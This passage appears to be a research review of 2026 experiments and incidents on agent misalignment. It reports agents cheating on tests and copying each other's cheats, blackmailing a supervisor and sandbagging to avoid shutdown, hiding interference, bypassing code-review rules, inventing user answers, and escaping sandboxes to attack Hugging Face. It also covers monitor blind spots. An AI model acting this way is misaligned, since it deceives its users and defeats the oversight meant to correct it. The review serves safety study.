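Some of the increase reflects greater competence. Zhao and colleagues examined cases in which memories had turned a safe response into an unsafe one, and found that some memories had merely helped the agent produce output in the right format. These made up 39% of such cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on household tasks, though the share was usually smaller. Adding examples of refusals to the memory reduced harmful actions, but the agents also completed fewer harmless tasks.

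### Comparing an agent with its unchanged twin

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that could revise themselves with otherwise identical agents that could not. The agents worked as personal assistants for a fictional user, with access to simulated emails, calendars, finances and health records. Each agent first did five ordinary tasks, after which the self-revising agents could change their instructions, memory or tools. The experimenters then turned revision off and gave every agent five safety tests, all of which could be completed safely.

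The agents that had revised themselves failed 316 of 720 safety tests (43.9%). The unchanged agents failed none, because Das and colleagues kept only tests that the unchanged agent had handled safely, and then revised those tests in search of versions that only the self-revising agent failed.

Their results for every version they tried give a fairer comparison. Self-revising agents failed 1,105 of 3,435 attempts (32.2%), 8 percentage points more than unchanged agents, which failed 833 (24.3%). Only the self-revising agent failed on 514 versions, but only the unchanged agent failed on 242, so the revisions also seem to have prevented some failures. Even the 8-point difference may be too high, because the search was designed to find versions that were harder for the self-revising agent.

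The failures included sharing private information, stating guesses as facts and acting without required confirmation. Skipping confirmation is close to oversight evasion because it gives the user less chance to intervene, but the agents usually skipped it because they had learned to value speed or completeness. *SEABench* did not test directly for power-seeking or for cheating on a score.

Changes to tools were the most harmful. In the selected tests, agents that could revise their tools failed 55.8% of the time, compared with 38.8% for those that could revise their instructions and 37.1% for those that could revise their memory. One agent wrote a tool that removed sensitive details only when specifically told to.

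Changes to an agent's tools are also harder to oversee. Das and colleagues built a monitor that read the reasoning of one model, Kimi K2.5. It caught about 90% of harmful outputs that followed changes to instructions or memory but only 54.8% of those that followed changes to tools. Once unsafe behavior is part of a tool's code, the agent can use the tool without reasoning about the harm.

### Why teammates make the world unstable

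An agent that works with others faces a changing environment even if the rules never change. Suppose the shop's repair agent shares the job with one teammate. The probability that the repair agent's action a leads from state s to state s′ is then

P_t(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π_t(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

Here b is the teammate's action, and π_t(b | s) is the probability that the teammate chooses it at time t. The environment's rules, P, are fixed, but π_t changes when the teammate learns something, and this changes the world the repair agent faces. For example, if the teammate stops reverting changes to the test files, editing the tests becomes a more reliable way to get a high score.

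A teammate can have this effect without being trained. A language model's behavior depends on the text in its context, so a new entry in a shared file can change its policy immediately. The agents also influence each other. If the repair agent cheats and a teammate copies it, the repair agent later reads a record of two cheats. Including every agent's memory in the state would make the system stationary again, but no agent would see that full state.

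### Cheating that spreads

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments on programming problems from *ImpossibleBench*, mostly with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. Each problem has a faulty test that an agent can pass only by cheating. In most of the team experiments, agents could read a file with their teammates' earlier submissions. Software labeled code "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it didn't, so the record showed cheating as success and honest work as failure.

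Teams cheated more than single agents even before there was anything to copy. With an empty record, 33% of team agents cheated in the first round, compared with 7% of agents working alone. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions saying that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When single agents read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and did not read it.

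Comparing team agents with agents working alone therefore overstates the influence of teammates. A better estimate comes from an experiment that varied the number of accepted cheats in the record, with 78 agents per condition.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

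A single example raised the cheating rate by 41 to 77 percentage points. In a related experiment, Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

An accepted cheat shows agents a method and suggests that it is allowed, and both seem to matter. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when the record included a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Seeing honest teammates fail also had a small effect, raising cheating from 0% to 14% when there was no cheat to copy.

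These experiments varied what agents saw but not how much time had passed. To study spread over time, Vaid built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbors, without labels. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 others were always honest. On one problem, the share of cheating agents rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Across all the networks, the cheating rate was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbor and 2% among the others. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rules, so a single cheater doesn't always lead others to cheat.

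Whether the habit carries over to new work depends on what the agent retains. After seeing an accepted cheat on one problem, 70% of agents cheated on the next problem in the same conversation, even though that problem's record was empty, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, respectively. This fits the idea that agents imitate the text in their context. However, gpt-5.6-luna reasons before it answers, so the protection that reasoning gave in the arithmetic task did not extend to cheating.

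Warnings helped most when they came early. After an honest teammate warned the group about the faulty test, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat, but 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

Something similar happened in a larger team of agents that Google DeepMind ran without a control group. Import AI (2026) reports that 100 research agents had solved 37 of 71 open problems when one found a flaw in the automatic grader. The exploit spread through a shared library, and within 27 minutes the team had "solved" the other 34. It is hard to tell how much of such spread comes from agents influencing one another. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a case in which agents shared exploits on a message board, and notes that those who found the board were probably already looking for ways to cheat.

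### Diffusion of responsibility

Teams can also become less safe without any agent copying bad behavior. *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on 12 tasks and found that teams did better on business goals but worse on alignment. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) investigated why.

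In one task, agents built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions asked the agents to catch at least 95% of cases and to keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. These goals conflict, because catching 95% of the 28 sepsis cases in the test group of 100 patients would cost at least $1,445 per patient. The experimenters compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all using the same model, and measured the share of sepsis cases that the finished program caught.

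With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for two weaker models. But more capable models did not always have larger gaps. When the task was to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 points for the other models.

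Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. The programmers worked on separate parts and often didn't run the complete program. Even when they noticed that it was missing patients, they were less likely to fix it. The average gap shrank from 24 points to 4 after a statistical adjustment for whether anyone had tested the program, noticed the harm and tried to fix it.

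This adjustment does not prove the cause, because the experimenters did not control which teams tested their work, and the language model that labeled these behaviors was given each run's outcome. The experiments with different team structures give stronger evidence. Putting one programmer in charge of the whole system's safety, and having the manager write a safety document, brought teams back to about the level of a single agent on the sepsis task. Group chat and mutual review did not work reliably. On the recommender task, diffusion of responsibility explained less of the gap.

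The study varied how the work was organized, and the teams did not learn or change between runs. It also did not measure reward hacking, since the agents had to choose between two stated goals that they couldn't both meet. Part of the effect may come from agents seeing less of the program, because an agent that works on one part has less reason to look at the whole.

### Sudden changes of goal or rule

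Menon and colleagues also tested a sudden change of goal. An agent spent 15 quarters maximizing profit. The experimenters then edited its system prompt to tell it to minimize emissions, without sending a message about the change, and ran it for 10 more quarters. The GPT and Gemini models reliably adopted the new goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept pursuing profit, but Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning usually switched.

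This matters for oversight because people may try to correct an agent by editing its instructions. If the agent carries on as before, the correction has failed, whether or not the agent meant to evade it. But the test can't distinguish an agent that ignored the new goal from one that didn't notice it. It measures whether agents follow a new instruction, not reward hacking, power-seeking or deliberate evasion. The change also always came after 15 quarters, so the test doesn't show whether a longer history makes correction harder.

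The audit in Vaid's experiments is closer to a rule change, and it measures reward hacking. However, the reversal was already in the record when the agent started, so the agent only read about a change that had happened to someone else.

A direct test would change the scoring rule halfway through some runs and compare them with runs of the same length that used only the old rule or only the new one. If agents cheated more after the change than agents in either comparison group did at the same stage, the change itself would be the likely cause. Both comparison groups are necessary because behavior can shift abruptly even when the rules stay the same, as it did when the customer-service agent received a high rating for one bad refund.

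## Tests of shutdown avoidance and power-seeking in language-model agents

The power-seeking theorems predict that many goals give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown and keep its resources. Researchers test language-model agents for this behavior by placing them in scenarios where someone wants to switch them off, replace them or limit their access. How often the agents resist overall depends heavily on how hard the experimenters looked for a scenario that produces resistance. Changing one condition in the same scenario gives better evidence about what causes resistance than the overall rate does.

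### An unfinished list of math problems

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group. They tested 13 models as agents. Each agent was given a list of math problems and had to run a command to get the next one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would shut the agent down. The researchers counted a run as resistance if the agent still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

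A clearer instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate of resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the instructions added that it should allow shutdown even if this interfered with its task. Its rate fell to 2% only when the instructions gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction".

One objection is that the agents' instructions conflicted, since they couldn't both accept the shutdown and finish the problems. According to Thorstad, a team at Google DeepMind eliminated resistance in three leading models by explaining that complying meant continuing to request problems. The models also complied when told they would be wiped and replaced with a more capable system, although a strong drive to survive should have produced some resistance in that case.

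Defenders of the experiment reply that the theory predicts an agent will avoid shutdown because shutdown would stop it from finishing its task, even if it has no drive to survive. This seems to be what happened. Schlatter and colleagues titled the published version of their study *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs*. Ambiguous instructions also don't explain Grok 4's behavior well, because Grok 4 usually kept working even after the instructions made clear which goal came first.

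Researchers still disagree about how reassuring it is that clear instructions usually work. If an agent's goals come only from its prompt, developers can add a rule that shutdown always comes first. Such a rule may fail if training has given the agent goals of its own, and developers can't write specific rules for conflicts they don't foresee. In February 2026, Palisade Research reported a similar result with a robot. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown reduced resistance in simulated trials but did not eliminate it.

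### Protecting itself or protecting the task

In *SurvAIval*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two motives by keeping a decision the same and changing who would suffer its consequences. They tested 15 models, from GPT-4o mini to recent ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon.

In one comparison, agents taking a short knowledge test deliberately gave wrong answers in 24% of runs when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5% when the score had no consequences. Commitment to a task does not easily explain this difference.

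Other comparisons suggest that the task or concern for other people explains the behavior. Agents that had to uninstall themselves and delete their memory resisted in 10% of runs, but in 54% when the memory held a clinic's only copy of some notes. When agents had to decide which services would survive a cost cut, they bent the rules to save an ordinary tool (64%) at least as often as to save themselves (51%).

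### Threats of replacement and conflicting goals

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) is the best-known study of models that face replacement. In the scenario that Thorstad describes, Claude 4 could infer from fictional company emails that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor canceled the shutdown.

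Anthropic's researchers also varied the threat and the goal conflict separately. According to Zhang and colleagues' summary of the results, models took harmful actions when threatened with replacement, even without a goal conflict. They also leaked confidential documents when their goal conflicted with the company's new direction, even without a threat.

Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the supervisor in 55.1% of the runs where it described the situation as real and 6.5% of those where it called the situation a test. The researchers sorted runs by what the model wrote and did not control what it believed, so this gap doesn't measure the effect of the belief. More careful reasoning in a run might make the model more likely both to notice the test and to reject blackmail. In a different set of scenarios, Zhang and colleagues told agents that they were in an evaluation, and the rate of self-preservation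 fell only from 68% to 60%.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) also points out that the test scenarios made harmful action the only way for the model to preserve its goal, so the model may have been solving the problem it was given, without any wish to protect itself.

The UK AI Security Institute tested the same two factors on a much larger scale, partly in scenarios adapted from Anthropic's. In *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), it independently varied 12 features of 11 scenarios and collected more than 600,000 runs from 23 models.

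Järviniemi and colleagues adjusted their scenarios using random combinations of the 12 features, which avoids a common error. If an experimenter instead adjusts a scenario that contains a threat until a model misbehaves, then removes the threat, the model may misbehave less. But some drop is likely whichever feature the experimenter removes, because the experimenter stopped at a version with an unusually high rate of misbehavior.

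Giving the agent an explicit goal, or a conflict between its values and those of the people around it, had the most consistent effects. In 92% of the cases where either made a clear difference, unsanctioned behavior increased. Threats to the agent had less consistent effects. Whether the behavior would achieve anything made little difference, which counts against the models having carefully calculated consequences. But the scenarios often contained only subtle cues about whether it would, while they described goal conflicts at length.

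More capable models tended to react more strongly to goal conflict, though some of these reactions may be harmless. The recent Claude models reacted most strongly in a scenario where a user asked for an urgent email opposing a purchase. They often asked the user for clarification before sending it, which counted as unsanctioned behavior.

Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) also found in *SchemeArena* that goals mattered more than threats. They gave five older models tasks from 400 scenarios and counted how often the agent covertly pursued some other aim. With no added goal or pressure, the rate was 22% to 32%. Pressure, such as a warning that failure would lead to replacement, added 2 to 8 percentage points. A stated long-term goal raised the rate to between 74% and 81% for four of the five models.

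These figures probably overstate the effect of a goal. The goals described power-seeking, such as ensuring the agent's own continued deployment, so an agent that followed its prompt would already meet half the definition of scheming. Ruan and colleagues also kept only scenarios in which some agent had schemed with a goal and a hint present, which risks the error that Järviniemi and colleagues tried to avoid.

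The monitor that judged the runs is another weakness. Compared with human labels, its accuracy and its precision (the share of flagged runs that really were scheming) were both 83.03%, and it missed no scheming. Those figures are possible only if it flagged every run in the sample, so the comparison doesn't show that it can recognize a run without scheming.

Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) note in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* that Anthropic has reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but they describe failures in new scenarios. In one, the project lead had overruled a research agent's objection to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and hid this from the team in 11. The other 11 models all sometimes interfered openly, but only Kimi K2.6 also did so covertly, in one run.

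Gemini hid its interference about as often when it wrote that the situation might be a test (7 of 12 runs) as when it didn't (4 of 8). The experimenters adjusted this scenario while testing it on Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, so the rates aren't a fair ranking of models or evidence of a trend since 2025.

### Blocked routes and higher stakes

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models in less dramatic situations, using seven workplace tasks such as keeping a cloud service from slowing down when its budget ran short. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, for example taking credits from another team or disabling a shutdown control. The models took the shortcut in 5.1% of 1,680 runs.

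The table shows how the rate changed when the experimenters altered one condition.

| What changed | Change in shortcut rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The official procedure could not succeed | +15.7 |
| The policy allowed the shortcut | +6.2 |
| The policy on the shortcut was vague | +4.8 |
| Success was critical | 0.0 |
| Success was critical and the agent's existence was at stake, compared with critical alone | −0.5 |
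| The permitted shortcut no longer helped | −7.6 |

Blocking the official procedure raised shortcuts from 4 in 210 runs to 37. Agents usually tried the official procedure first and took the shortcut when that procedure stalled or failed. Similarly, agents in *ImpossibleBench* cheated less if they could stop and ask for a human. In a small follow-up with two Gemini models, providing an approved way to report the obstacle cut shortcuts from 13 in 18 runs to 4. A reminder of the policy had the same effect.

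The last row best supports the idea that agents take such actions because the actions are useful, since the policy allowed the shortcut in both conditions and only the shortcut's usefulness differed. It doesn't show that agents seek resources in general, because the shortcut was useful for an assigned task.

Higher stakes had no effect in *Instrumental Choices*, but they had the largest effect of eight conditions in *SurvAIval*. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison in 12 scenarios where a user leaves the agent to decide on a step that will end or restrict its own operation. For example, a hospital pharmacy agent has to report faults in its own dose checks. Agents resisted and the step did not happen in 24% of runs when they would be permanently deleted, compared with 12% when they would only be restricted and would keep their data.

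The results may differ because the agents had different ways to respond. Raising the stakes may affect an agent's behavior only when the agent can do something to reduce them. In *SurvAIval*, the agent could avoid deletion by not taking the step. Several shortcuts in *Instrumental Choices*, such as taking another team's credits, would not obviously protect the agent from anything.

Some other conditions in *SurvAIval* had smaller effects. Agents blocked the step 8 percentage points less often when someone else could reliably take over their work. The drop was the same when the step would happen by default unless the agent intervened, although agents then objected more.

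The averages combine models that responded very differently. Lowering the stakes reduced the rate by 39 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 but barely changed it for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Haiku 5.5 often just returned the decision to the user, which Zhang and colleagues count as delay but acknowledge can be reasonable.

Agents resisted most often when they had to give up access or computing power, doing so in 69% of runs across the wider set of scenarios. Resistance to shutdown ranked near the middle of the nine kinds of decision. This suggests that tests focused on shutdown may miss a more common form of power-seeking. But each kind of decision had its own scenarios, so other differences between the scenarios could explain the result.

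### Telling agents that someone is watching

Supervision had weak and inconsistent effects in these tests. In *SurvAIval*, telling agents that an outside reviewer would receive the full log lowered the rate of blocked outcomes by 4 points, which could be chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from −9 to +1). Järviniemi and colleagues also found small effects, whose direction varied between models and scenarios.

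Supervision sometimes seemed to increase scheming. In *SchemeArena*, three models schemed about 5 percentage points more often when the prompt said that someone was monitoring their actions but not their reasoning. Elstner reports a study by Mia Hopman and colleagues in which agents almost never schemed under ordinary conditions but could scheme often when given prompts written to encourage independence. According to Zhang and colleagues, under one such prompt, a model in that study schemed up to 25 percentage points more often when it learned that the user would later read its spreadsheet.

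These results don't refute the theory that agents respond to oversight when it affects their reward. The prompts mentioned a reviewer, but no penalty followed during the run, and the models were no longer learning. In the Absent Supervisor grid world, by contrast, training repeatedly penalized the model for crossing the tile when the supervisor was present.

Detection still depends on what the overseer can see. In 43% of the *SurvAIval* runs with self-preservation, the agent promised to take the step or claimed to have taken it, but its tool-use record showed that it had not. An overseer who read only the conversation would have mistaken these runs for compliance.

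### Stop requests that an agent can't verify

An agent may also ignore a stop request because it can't tell who sent it. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted stop requests into records of software tasks and asked seven models to continue from that point. The main test, unlike an earlier version, gave agents a tool to check whether a request came from their operator. The researchers also hid stop requests in files that the agents read while working, and the right response to those was to carry on.

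The table shows results on Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks.

| Model | Did not stop, could verify the request | Did not stop, could not verify it | Stopped for a hidden request, could not verify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
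| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |

When models couldn't verify requests, the ones that stopped most reliably for direct requests were also the easiest for an outsider to stop. A model can therefore have a low rate of shutdown resistance because it readily obeys anyone. Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of direct requests when it couldn't verify them but none when it could, which looks more like caution than resistance.

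The verification tool may not account for the whole effect, because the main test also named a trusted operator and reminded agents that they could check each request. Even after confirming that a request was genuine, some agents kept working, often explaining that the task came first.

The missing information here was who had sent the request. In the partially observable off-switch game, the agent and the human each know something different about whether an action is worthwhile. None of these benchmarks varied what the agent knows separately from what the human knows, so they don't test the game's prediction that telling the human more can make the agent defer less.

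### Early and late interruptions

Biyani and colleagues also varied when the request arrived, which comes closer to testing the effect of task length. On SWE-bench, the share of requests that agents did not obey rose from 0.3% near the start of the conversation to 1.2% near the end. DeepSeek's rate rose from 1.6% to 6.1%. Agents that were interrupted late were more likely to explain that they had nearly finished.

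Discounting can explain such a rise. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 only when it finishes a task, k steps from now. With a discount factor of γ, continuing is worth γᵏ. If γ is 0.9, continuing is worth 0.35 ten steps before the end and 0.9 one step before. An agent rewarded at every step would lose less by stopping late than early, because fewer steps would remain.

On Terminal-Bench 2, the rate instead peaked at 4.5% around the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end. Qwen's rate fell from 21.6% to 2.9%, mainly because it described the request as suspicious less often. A later request follows both more text and more completed work, so neither result isolates the effect of length.

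None of these experiments tested the horizon in the power-seeking theorems, which is how much weight an agent gives to its future. That weight would have to come largely from training, and the experimenters used models that were already trained. The closest comparison is in *SurvAIval*, where agents resisted deletion, which removes all their later options, more than restriction. The theorems would suggest this result, but a model that imitates how people or fictional robots react to death might do the same, and the runs lasted at most 20 turns. Ruan and colleagues gave agents "long-term" goals in short tasks, so they did not test a longer horizon either.

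When Järviniemi and colleagues lengthened their scenario prompts with irrelevant text, unsanctioned behavior rose in Anthropic's models, fell in Meta's and hardly changed in Google's.

Business simulations run for much longer. *Vending-Bench* (2025) had models operate a simulated vending machine, and a later version lasts a simulated year. In the 2025 paper, agents sometimes misread their situation, for example by assuming an order had already arrived, and then got stuck in loops or gave up. These breakdowns generally came well after the model's memory had filled, so a full memory was not the direct cause. They were failures of competence rather than attempts to gain power.

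*AutoVend* (2026) notes that tests of this kind judge agents mainly by their economic results. A high profit doesn't show whether the agent acquired more than the business needed or misled its owner to get it. *CoffeeBench* (2026) does study misconduct in a simulated economy of several firms, whose agents are under pressure to meet performance targets. Schemes in this economy need a willing partner, so the rate of misconduct depends on the other agents as well as on the length of the simulation.

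## Reports from agents in real use

Agents in real use work on live systems, where requirements change, supervisors miss things, and a session lasts as long as the work does. A business simulation can cover a whole year, but its designers wrote the rules and can read every log. Agents in real use are also usually not being tested, so they are less likely to behave well merely because they recognize a test.

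Reports from real use lack controlled comparisons. Companies rarely give an agent the same job twice, once with a supervisor and once without. People who assign longer jobs often also assign harder ones and give the agent more access, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of length. The number of runs may also be unknown, and ten incidents in a thousand jobs would suggest a much higher risk than ten in ten million.

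### Inside four AI companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited reasoning, along with information about how staff used and monitored AI. METR concluded that these agents could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it highly robust against efforts to stop it.

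The companies could redact non-public information about themselves from what METR published. Any company could also quietly withdraw before approving such information for release, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with the companies affected some of its decisions, such as which redactions to contest.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intention. They come from four places.

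| Where METR found the incidents | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's system cards (reports published with new models) | 21 |
| METR's own capability tests | 18 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies in the assessment, which shared them anonymously | 2 |

METR believes that most of the 24 publicly reported incidents occurred in real use. It excluded tests designed to provoke misbehavior, so in the 18 cases from its own tests, agents cheated on tasks meant to measure ability. In one of the 44 incidents, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, an agent faked a screenshot of a web app and presented it as proof that the task was complete. In another, an agent accidentally saw the correct answer to a question and widened its margin of error so that its estimate would not look suspiciously precise.

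The list shows what agents have done, but not how often. METR picked its 18 cases as the most interesting of more than 100 cheating solutions. Almost half the list comes from Anthropic's system cards, which may reflect how much Anthropic publishes more than how its models behave. A company that disclosed nothing would not appear in the public part of the list.

Selection also affects a reassuring finding. In 25 incidents the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone, but it never effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs. METR infers that routine monitoring could have caught every case. But an agent that did erase the evidence would be much less likely to end up on the list. METR says it can't rule out far more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

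### Cheating on METR's longest tasks

In METR's own tests, agents cheated in at least 16% of the apparently successful runs on the tasks that take people longest, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). Secure AI Now describes the same tasks as the hardest ones. Both descriptions can be true, so the figure can't be used to separate the effect of length from that of difficulty.

The rate is a share of apparent successes, not of all runs, so it can be higher for long tasks than for short ones even if the agent cheats equally often on both. Suppose an agent cheats its way to a passing score in 5% of runs, however long the task is. If it also passes 80% of short tasks honestly, cheating accounts for about 6% of its passes. If it passes only 26% of long tasks honestly, cheating accounts for about 16%. The share of successes is still the right number for someone deciding whether to trust a finished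 piece of work.

Rates of attempted cheating can be much higher. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its attempts at one hard programming task, as quoted in 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, traces this figure to an early version of MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents recreate existing programs without seeing the source code. In SWE-Marathon, attempts to cheat were most common on tasks that involved rebuilding existing software, so the kind of task may explain the 80% rate as well as the task's length does.

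Cheating distorts estimates of how long a task an agent can handle. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon at 11.3 hours when it counted cheating as failure, and at more than 270 hours when it counted cheating as success. The higher estimate is beyond the range METR considers reliable.

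METR distinguishes cheating to finish a task from acting to gain lasting power. Agents that faced hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to complete the task, or to appear to have done so. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. METR gave little weight to tests designed to measure misbehavior, so this judgment is largely independent of the shutdown and blackmail experiments. It also predates the Hugging Face incident of July 2026.

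### Ordinary coding sessions

Most users never give an agent a task as hard as METR's. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Transluce, 2026) examines 8,600 real coding sessions from a public collection called SWE-chat and from Transluce's own work. Unlike METR's list of incidents, this study covers a known number of sessions, including those in which nothing went wrong.

Transluce looked for two behaviors. "Overselling" means describing the work to the user more favorably than the evidence supports, when an accurate report would have been easy. "Monitor evasion" means weakening a check on the agent's own work without the user's permission. Repairing a faulty test doesn't count, but deleting the part that failed does.

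Claude Opus 5, a language model, judged each session using detailed written rules. It marked a case as severe if the behavior was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting unreviewed code into a live product. The researchers developed the rules by manually checking samples and having a second model argue against each severe verdict.

In SWE-chat, 1.9% of sessions contained severe monitor evasion and 1.8% contained severe overselling. In one severe case, the project's settings required another person's approval before anyone could merge new code into the main version. The agent removed that requirement, merged its code and then restored the requirement, telling the user only that it was merging. In another, an agent had to ask the user to make a series of design decisions, but the question tool was broken and returned sixteen empty answers, so the agent invented the user's choices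 and recorded them as real.

The second case began when a faulty tool gave the agent empty answers instead of information. The agent could have reported the empty answers, so the missing information doesn't excuse what it did. The case shows that a faulty tool can create an unplanned opportunity for deception, which is hard to reproduce in a test where all the tools work.

Agents often described skipping a check as "pragmatic", especially when they considered a change minor. One first reasoned that it should follow the workflow the user had requested, then decided that a small fix didn't need it. This behavior looks more like impatience with procedure than an attempt to gain power.

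Transluce broke its results down by model but not by session length, so they don't show whether unsafe behavior is more common in longer sessions. A breakdown by length would still need careful interpretation, because longer sessions give an agent more opportunities to act unsafely, and a single instance counts even if the agent later admits or repairs it. The comparison between models is also unreliable, because people used different models for different work.

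The results also show how a simple comparison of sessions with and without review rules could wrongly suggest that the rules cause evasion. Nearly half of the severe monitor-evasion cases came from a single user, possibly because that user's sessions had explicit rules for code review. Without those cases, the rate would be roughly 1%. Agents can evade review only where it exists, so sessions with more oversight will tend to contain more recorded evasion.

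The judge had only the transcript, so it could miss cases where an agent misled the user by leaving something out. The transcript also sometimes didn't make clear whether a user minded a bypass. In one session, for example, the agent repeatedly overrode the protection on the main version of the code, and the user responded by asking for more changes.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke out of their isolated environments and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. This happened during evaluations, not customer use, but the agents affected real systems whose owners had no part in the test.

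There are two main accounts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) covers events from May to July and the company's own failings. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents' messages and reasoning for METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. They spent six days at OpenAI and analyzed about 1,300 transcripts, mostly with the help of AI. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate, and their scope did not include how well its safeguards worked. The account of what staff saw and missed therefore comes only from OpenAI.

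Several assumptions about the environment failed together. The agents were supposed to work alone, but they found a way to message one another through a shared service for installing software. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They divided up the work and shared discoveries. One agent handed its research to another that had the same task and a larger budget, so a project could continue after the run that started it had ended.

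Many of the tasks also seem to have been impossible. The test, ExploitGym, asks agents to exploit a flaw in software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, yet those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one they had solved. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of working longer. Agents may keep working for longer when they are stuck, and OpenAI found that agents using very large amounts of reasoning drove most of the incident.

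Staff did not see enough of what the agents were doing. OpenAI already had software that monitored models' reasoning, but it was not running on these evaluations. According to OpenAI, the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. In late May, one internal team had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who responded to a related outage in July did not know about the board. Their repairs happened to erase it, and agents built another within days.

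The agents also lacked information about the scorer. After reading public material about ExploitGym, they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained the answer, but OpenAI's version had no such check. Many agents already had an answer that would have passed, yet they spent days trying to learn how the scorer worked and how to make their cheating look legitimate. Wijk and colleagues think this was the main motive for attacking Hugging Face, where the agents hoped to find clues about the scorer.

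In *ImpossibleBench*, hiding the tests nearly eliminated cheating, but hiding a checker can also give a capable agent a reason to look for information about it. Which effect is larger probably depends on how well the environment confines the agent.

### Why the incident cannot rank its causes

If the attack required an impossible task, a way to communicate and the absence of a monitor, removing any one of them would have prevented it, so no single condition could be said to have contributed most. If each condition instead made an attack more likely, estimating their separate effects would require many runs in which only one condition changed, and the incident doesn't provide them.

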